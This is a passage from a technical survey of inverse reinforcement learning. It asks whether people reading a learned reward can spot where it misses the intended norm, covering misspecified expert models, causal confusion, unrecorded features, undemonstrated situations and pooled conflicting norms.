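Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, let the examiner correct a reward as well as reject it. They imagine a self-driving car whose recordings show drivers stopping for people with dogs, but contain no dogs on their own. The car might learn to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, even a plastic bag. All of these fit the recordings. The method works as follows:

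1. The agent infers a distribution over rewards from ranked trajectories and selects the most probable reward.
2. The examiner picks a situation from the recordings. The agent reports its reward there and how much each feature contributed.
3. If the explanation looks wrong, the agent offers another one, from a different reward that also fits the recordings. The examiner says which is closer to being right.
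4. The agent updates its distribution, and the exam starts again.

This is useful because an explanation of a familiar situation can reveal a mistake about an unfamiliar one. If a car stops for someone walking a dog, but the dog contributes almost nothing to the reward, the car probably won't stop for a stray dog.

The fuller *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* reports results from five simulated worlds. In most of them, some features always occurred together in the recordings but not later. Adding more recordings stopped helping after 128 trajectories when the reward was a weighted sum of features, and after 1,024 when it was a neural network, because the extra recordings contained nothing new. Comparisons between explanations did help. In a coin-collecting game where the coins and enemies later changed colour, agents trained on the uncorrected reward scored 0 on average. Agents trained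 on a reward corrected with 256 comparisons averaged about 29.1, and agents trained on the true reward averaged 29.3.

In a world with lava, saliency maps showed that lava mattered but not whether the agent should seek or avoid it, because they ignore the direction of a feature's effect. Gradients that kept their signs showed the direction too. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the list of weights, so an examiner could identify the reward by supplying the correct explanation, but that would mean writing down the whole reward. Choosing between two explanations is easier. In theory, each choice between random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate 99% of them.

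Mahmud and colleagues do not report using human examiners, and they assume that the examiner's feedback is correct. Real examiners might approve an explanation because it sounds plausible, as the intensive-care doctor may have done with the boundary for low blood pressure.

### Language models with known goals

Researchers can also test whether they can recover a goal from a language model's answers when they already know the goal. Beigi and colleagues did this when they compared inferred and true rewards. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put simpler goals in the prompt. The prompt also described someone asking a speaker for an opinion on, say, a cake they had baked, and gave the speaker's true rating out of five stars. The model then chose from eight replies, such as describing the cake as "not amazing".

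Murthy and colleagues explained the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of a reply grows exponentially with a weighted sum:

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The three terms represent giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. When the prompt told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to be kind, the inferred weights shifted as expected, and by more than people's weights do under the same instructions. The fitted weights also predicted replies not used in the fitting, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

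This is a fairly lenient test. An instruction to be kind doesn't specify a correct value for $\omega_{\text{soc}}$, so the test can confirm only the direction of the change. The formula also includes only three motives, so a model with a fourth would appear to have some mixture of those three.

Training goals are harder to use as a standard, because training may not succeed. Murthy and colleagues expected models trained on feedback that stressed truthfulness to put more weight on information than models trained on feedback that stressed harmlessness. But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback. When an inferred goal differs from the training goal, the difference alone doesn't show whether the inference is wrong or the model never acquired the goal.

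### Planting flaws for readers to find

The most direct way to test the third premise would be to give people learned rewards with known flaws and see whether they notice. Researchers could infer a set of rewards from demonstrations, then add flaws to some and leave the rest alone. The flaws should resemble mistakes that IRL might make, such as a missing penalty for theft, a bonus for braking when the dashboard light is on, or a large payoff somewhere the expert never went. Each reader would get the intended norm in ordinary words, a description of the environment, and either the reward or an explanation of it. They would then say whether the reward is sound and predict what an agent trained on it would do, including after the environment changes. A second group would watch a trained agent instead, and comparing the groups would show whether reading the reward reveals anything that watching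 the agent doesn't.

The test needs to include undamaged rewards, because a reader who rejected everything would catch every flaw. Suppose readers reject 80% of the flawed rewards and 10% of the sound ones, and that one reward in twenty is flawed. A reward they approve then has about a 1.2% chance of being flawed, down from 5%. But about 70% of the rewards they reject are sound, and a company that kept discarding sound rewards might soon stop listening to its readers.

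Existing studies cover parts of this test. Gleave and colleagues planted a flaw, Mirage, to test distance measures rather than people. Merker and colleagues had people correct a real gap in a learned reward without showing them the reward. Wehner and colleagues used neural networks in place of readers, and Sapora and colleagues published reward code without testing whether anyone could predict its effects. Muslimani and colleagues came closest, because their participants judged reward functions by reading them and the researchers could check those judgments against trained agents. The full test would also require researchers to use rewards learned from demonstrations, plant the flaws themselves and ask readers to say what was wrong.

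## Where learned rewards miss the intended norm, and whether reading shows it

Flaws planted for such a test should resemble the ones that learning from demonstrations actually produces. Some of these are much easier to see in a reward than others, which matters for the fourth premise, that inspection reveals the errors that matter. The best case for that premise is a learned reward that is a short list of named features, each with a weight, read by someone who understands the job and knows the intended norm. If this reader misses an error, anyone who has to study a neural network will probably miss it too.

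### Demonstrators who break the norm

IRL infers what the demonstrators wanted, so if they shoplift, the learned reward will favor shoplifting. Arnold and colleagues consider this a weakness of machine learning in general, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon sounded like a Nazi supporter.

A clear reward makes the fault easier to find. If every recording shows a thief, the learned reward must make leaving with unpaid goods worth at least as much as paying for them. A reader who lists the forbidden acts and works out the reward for each will find this. Reading the reward from top to bottom is less reliable because the fault may be a missing entry, as with the shop's payoffs.

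A few thieves among many honest customers are harder to spot. If 95 customers in 100 pay and the other five steal, maximum-entropy IRL makes paying worth ln 19, or about 2.9, more than stealing. An agent that maximises this reward will pay, and a reader who sees theft ranked below paying will probably approve. But the 2.9 measures how rarely these customers stole, not how seriously anyone takes theft. If it is a fixed penalty in the reward, the agent will steal whenever theft offers an extra gain of more than 2.9.

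One remedy is to discard the demonstrations that break the norm, provided somebody can recognise them. Arnold and colleagues prefer to give the agent the norm directly. In their example, an agent on a 3-by-3 grid can reach either of two goals, but the easier one is forbidden. An ordinary agent goes to the forbidden goal, while an agent with a rule against entering the forbidden corner learns to go to the other goal, even if the forbidden one has a higher reward. Somebody has to write that one-line rule, so the norm no longer comes from the demonstrations.

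### Irrational demonstrators

People also demonstrate badly without meaning to. Everyone plans imperfectly, so a learner has to work out which actions reflect what a person wants and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't settle this, even with a preference for simple explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

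1. Behaviour depends on a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions, biases included. At best, recordings reveal the policy $\pi = p(R)$.
2. Any reward fits any policy if the planner is suitable. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.
3. If $R$ and $p$ fit, so do the opposite reward $-R$ and the planner $-p$, which swaps the signs of any reward before planning with $p$.
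4. Simplicity doesn't single out the right pair of reward and planner.
5. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions".

Take a shopper who always pays. Each row of this table explains the behaviour perfectly:

| Reward for paying | Reward for stealing | Reward for leaving with nothing | How the shopper chooses |
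|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | Takes the best option |
| −30 | −10 | 0 | Takes the worst option |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Pays, whatever the rewards are |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | Wants to steal but always settles for second best |

Watching the shopper in other shops helped to separate a fear of the fine from an objection to theft, but it doesn't help here. A shopper with reversed rewards who always takes the worst option by those rewards behaves exactly like an ordinary shopper in every shop. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that if any reward might be the true one, then whatever an agent does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

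The claim about simplicity is surprising because preferring simple theories usually helps when several fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a reward and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always follows the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does with a planner that considers only the next reward. Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so a sensible reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

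Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. The argument about the opposite reward is more secure, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little complexity.

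One reply is that nobody seriously believes people try to get the worst outcome, so modest assumptions should be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and their judgments often match, so they must already share some assumptions. The hope is that a few of these, with enough data, would determine the rest.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner that wrongly assumed the standard kind of noisy rationality inferred rewards very badly, both in random test problems and in a driving task. In many cases, the learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. For a short-sighted driver, assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

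Somebody still has to supply the type of bias. Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried to learn biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe the method as starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to fit a systematically irrational person. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and his co-authors concluded that learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this difficulty.

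A reader can supply some of the missing assumptions. The data can't rule out a reward that charges customers for paying, or one that gives zero for everything, but anyone who saw either would reject it at once. A reward that merely restates the policy is also easy to recognise, because it lists what to do in each situation and mentions no goal. Readers miss errors when the reward looks believable.

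### A wrong model of how the expert chooses

Suppose a man values comfort today at 4 and healthy teeth two steps from now at 10. He is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the teeth count for only 2.5 today and he skips the dentist. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that healthy teeth are worth less than 4.9 to him, since otherwise he would have gone. A learned reward of 4 for comfort and 4.5 for teeth looks normal to a stranger, though the man himself might object to it.

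Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors of this kind the standard models of an expert can tolerate. The weaker of their two criteria requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| What the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
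|---|---|---|
| The expert is always optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is true |
| Better actions are exponentially more likely | Any pattern of mistakes in which the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only the wrong amount of noise |
| The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only the wrong weight on randomness |

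The middle row is encouraging for approximate models, because a learner can be quite wrong about the pattern of an expert's mistakes and still find the best policies. But none of the models is reliable if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that small errors in the assumptions used to learn a reward can produce large errors in the reward itself. They measured the errors in the reward with a STARC distance, scaled so that 1 means two rewards rank policies in opposite orders and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can produce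 a distance of about 0.5, except in environments where actions make no difference.

The cause is potential shaping. Suppose an expert can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour that earns nothing. Adding 900 to the reward for the detour's first step and subtracting 1,000 from the second leaves the detour's total discounted reward unchanged if the discount factor is 0.9, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore can't distinguish this reward from the original. If the expert's discount factor is really 0.89, the changes raise the detour's total by 10, making it better than the direct route.

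Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the choice that a learned reward leads to. A walker who takes route B on 50.5% of days seems to prefer it by 0.02, and one who takes it on 49.5% of days seems to prefer route A by the same amount. An agent that maximises the learned reward always takes B in the first case and A in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make the rewards large without changing the underlying preference.

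Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also have a worst case, in which an almost correct model of a person leads to a very large error in the reward. But to construct it, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under milder conditions, they prove that

$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, E_s\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

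Here $\theta^*$ is the list of numbers that defines the true reward, and $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's estimate of it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real ones $\pi^*$, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant $c$ is larger when the data distinguish more sharply between rewards. The limit on the error shrinks in proportion as the model of the person improves.

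The main condition is roughly that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, improving the chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that even some simple navigation problems break this condition.

The limit can also be very loose. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues prove that the average $D_{\text{KL}}$ is at most

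$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*| ,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and real discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40. For comparison, if a person takes one action 97% of the time and the model treats all four as equally likely, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is only about 1.2.

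Hong and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the bound. Ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Its estimate was poor when it assumed near-perfect piloting, but improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the people's real behaviour into its model of the pilots.

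These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two groups asked different questions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward, and in each experiment the learner had only one number to find, such as the position of the pad, which left no room for shaping. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two rewards, since rewards with similar numbers can produce opposite preferences. Their own results show what could happen, not what usually happens. They note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still among them.

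Another remedy is to avoid modelling the mistakes at all. Kim and colleagues' method requires only a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. They prove that in some cases its error can be as small as one likes while the error of a standard maximum-entropy learner stays above a fixed amount. But declaring the right limits also requires knowledge about people.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully because of these problems. A careful reader would notice entries of 900 and −1,000 in a reward for a trip worth 1, but wouldn't notice that the teeth were undervalued, and could correct the position of the landing pad only by already knowing where it was.

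### Rewards that track the wrong feature

A learner can model the expert well and still reward something that merely accompanies what the expert cares about. The example of the car that brakes when its dashboard light is on comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which used it to explain a problem with behavioural cloning. A clone that sees both the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. Despite having more information, it drives worse than a clone that sees only the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

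De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in real experiments. They cite a driving study in which one clone also received the car's past positions. It did better than the clone without them on the usual test of a trained model, predicting the expert's actions in recordings it hadn't seen. But on the road it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

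Their remedy is to train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden, and then find out which subset is right. The learner can ask the expert what to do in the states where the network's actions differ most between subsets. It can also act using each subset and compare the rewards it earns, but that isn't possible in IRL, where the learner has to infer the reward.

The problem persists in current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, from November 2026, lists policies that repeat their last action, or that follow the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It notes that each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and calls these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

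These experiments all concern copied policies. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same mistake in a learned reward "reward confusion". The best measurements of it come from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural rewards on 52,326 comparisons between trajectories for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained agents on those rewards. They used comparisons instead of demonstrations, but the mistake could arise in the same way with either.

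| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the agent that failed than for the one that succeeded. In the feeding task, the failing agent averaged 277 and the successful one 124. So the failing agents were doing what the learned reward favoured, and their training hadn't gone wrong.

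The feeding robot shows how small the mistake can be. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward favoured a lower signed difference in position between spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a shorter distance. If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, both rules give −10 to a spoon 10 centimetres in front and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. For a spoon 10 centimetres behind, the correct rule gives −10 and the learned one gives +10. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

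A reader would catch many errors of this type. A weight on the dashboard light looks wrong to anyone who drives, and a weight on the score display in Seaquest also looks wrong. The error in the feeding reward is harder to catch, because "less reward the further the spoon is in front of the mouth" sounds right until the reader thinks of a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues' saliency maps helped explain why the reaching robot folded its arm and spun. They showed that the reward increased as the robot's hand moved away from the target in one direction. But the researchers already knew that the robot had failed and were looking for the reason.

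The robots did better with fewer irrelevant inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds unrelated to the true reward, the reaching robot improved almost in proportion to the number removed. They also recommend using more varied data and asking people more questions during training. A person who can read the reward could help by pointing out irrelevant inputs to remove.

An agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward, and reading the reward won't reveal this. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. The reward for getting the coin is correct and easy to read, so the mistake shows only in what the agent does when the coin is somewhere else.

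### Features that the expert used but nobody recorded

An expert may act on something the learner never sees. In the braking example, as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes it, a hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so if the hazard is missing from the data, the light looks like the cause of the braking.

Suppose a driver always stops for sirens, even at a green light, but the recordings have no sound. If a siren sounded at 20 of 1,000 green lights, the recordings show the driver stopping at 2% of them for no visible reason. Maximum-entropy IRL treats these stops as random errors and gives driving on a reward about 3.9 (ln 49) higher than stopping. If other cars usually pulled over too, the learned reward might favor stopping when they do, which fails when the agent is the only car in front of the ambulance.

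Rawat and Rust explain that economists would usually assume the driver knew something that wasn't in the data. That explains the 2% better than carelessness does, but it doesn't tell us that the missing information was the siren.

Recording more features is the natural remedy, but each extra input gives the learner another chance to pick up the wrong one. It is probably safer to ask experts what they pay attention to and record that, though this is still incomplete because people can't always say what they are responding to.

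A clear reward contains no visible error in this case, because "Drive on at green lights" is correct 98% of the time. Someone who knows the job might notice that the reward leaves out sirens, but only by comparing it with a list of their own. The intensive-care doctor who reviewed a reward built from five measurements was well placed to do this, but a programmer would not have been.

### Situations that nobody demonstrated

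The better people obey a prohibition, the fewer recordings show anyone breaking it. Arnold and colleagues give the example of stabbing someone. Nobody wants a robot to learn by trial and error that this is wrong, and a learner that only watches can't choose what it sees. They argue that people have norms partly so that nobody has to experience a forbidden act to know it is forbidden.

A learner can infer something from an option that experts never take, but the evidence grows slowly. If cooks held a knife near another person on 10,000 occasions and never stabbed anyone, we can say with 95% confidence that they stab people on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such occasions. Under maximum entropy, the reward for stabbing must then be lower than the reward for carrying on cooking by at least ln 3,333, or about 8.1. A million occasions would raise this gap only to 12.7. A larger penalty fits the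 recordings even better, so the size of the learned penalty depends mainly on the limit the researcher put on the weights. If the penalty is 13, an agent that could gain 15 from stabbing someone would do it.

A reader can check for this by comparing the penalty with the largest gain the agent could make. More generally, reading a reward has the greatest advantage over watching the agent in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Michaud and colleagues could tell where their grid reward would fail by imagining an object that removes all the goals. But they had to think of the object first. Likewise, if a reward has no entry for stabbing, readers have to think of stabbing themselves.

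Observing experts in carefully chosen environments helps fill ordinary gaps in the data, but it can't cover events such as a stabbing, which can't be staged. People can instead answer questions about imagined cases or state the rule in words. Arnold and colleagues point to a method that turns spoken instructions into temporal logic, which would let a person give a robot the prohibition without demonstrating anything.

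### Experts who follow different norms

Most IRL methods treat all demonstrations as if they came from people with the same reward. Kim and colleagues allow their demonstrators to differ in skill, but still assume one reward is right for all of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Pooling demonstrations from people who follow different norms can produce a reward that matches none of those norms. Suppose half the drivers in a data set come from a country that drives on the left and half from one that drives on the right. If the only feature is the car's position across the road, with −1 for the left lane and 1 for the right, the average is 0, which is also the value for a car in the middle of the road. Maximum-entropy IRL gives the feature a weight of 0, so the learned reward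 is the same wherever the car is on the road.

A reader would notice this, since everybody knows that drivers keep to one side. The problem is harder to notice when the groups are uneven. Suppose a learner has to choose between two lanes and 70% of the recorded trips use the left one. The learned reward for the left lane is then higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which looks like a mild preference. But the pooled recordings, and therefore the reward, would be the same whether each person drives on the left 70% of the time or two groups follow strict and opposite rules.

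Researchers should keep data on who made each trip, because it would make the difference obvious. They could then learn a separate reward for each group, as some of the recent work on language models does for separate audiences. A person could read the two rewards side by side and see that they conflict. Someone would still have to decide which norm the agent should follow, because the demonstrations don't determine it.

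People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even when reading the same clear reward, one person might therefore dismiss a behaviour as a lapse while another recognises it as a custom.

### What a reader would catch

The table assumes a perfectly clear reward and a reader who knows the job and the intended norm.

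| Failure | What goes wrong | Best evidence | Remedy | Would the reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators break the norm | The reward makes the breach pay | The shop example, where thieves teach theft | Discard the breaches or state the norm | Yes, by working out what each breach earns, but a few offenders among many honest people are easy to miss |
| Demonstrators plan badly | The behaviour fits many pairs of reward and planner, including the opposite reward | A proof that any reward fits some planner | Assume the right type of bias | Yes if the reward is absurd, rarely if it is believable |
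| The learner has a wrong model of the expert | The learner mistakes a bias for a preference | Proofs that tiny errors can give unrelated rewards, and tests in which better models gave better rewards | Improve the model, or declare limits on the expert's shortfall | Only if the numbers look bizarre |
| The reward tracks the wrong feature | Something that accompanies the goal replaces it | A feeding reward with 97.6% accuracy whose agent succeeded 60.3% of the time | Remove irrelevant inputs, vary the data and ask people more questions | Often, though a distance with the wrong sign is easy to overlook |
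| Nobody recorded a feature the expert used | The learner sees carelessness or finds a substitute | The siren example and the hidden road hazard | Ask experts what they attend to and record it | Only by knowing what should be on the list |
| Nobody demonstrated the situation | The data barely limit the reward there | A grid reward that worked in tests but would favour removing the goals | Ask about imagined cases or state the rule | Only by thinking of the situation |
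| Experts follow different norms | Pooling turns strict rules into weak preferences | The two-lane example | Record who demonstrated what and learn separate rewards | Rarely from a pooled reward, easily from separate ones |
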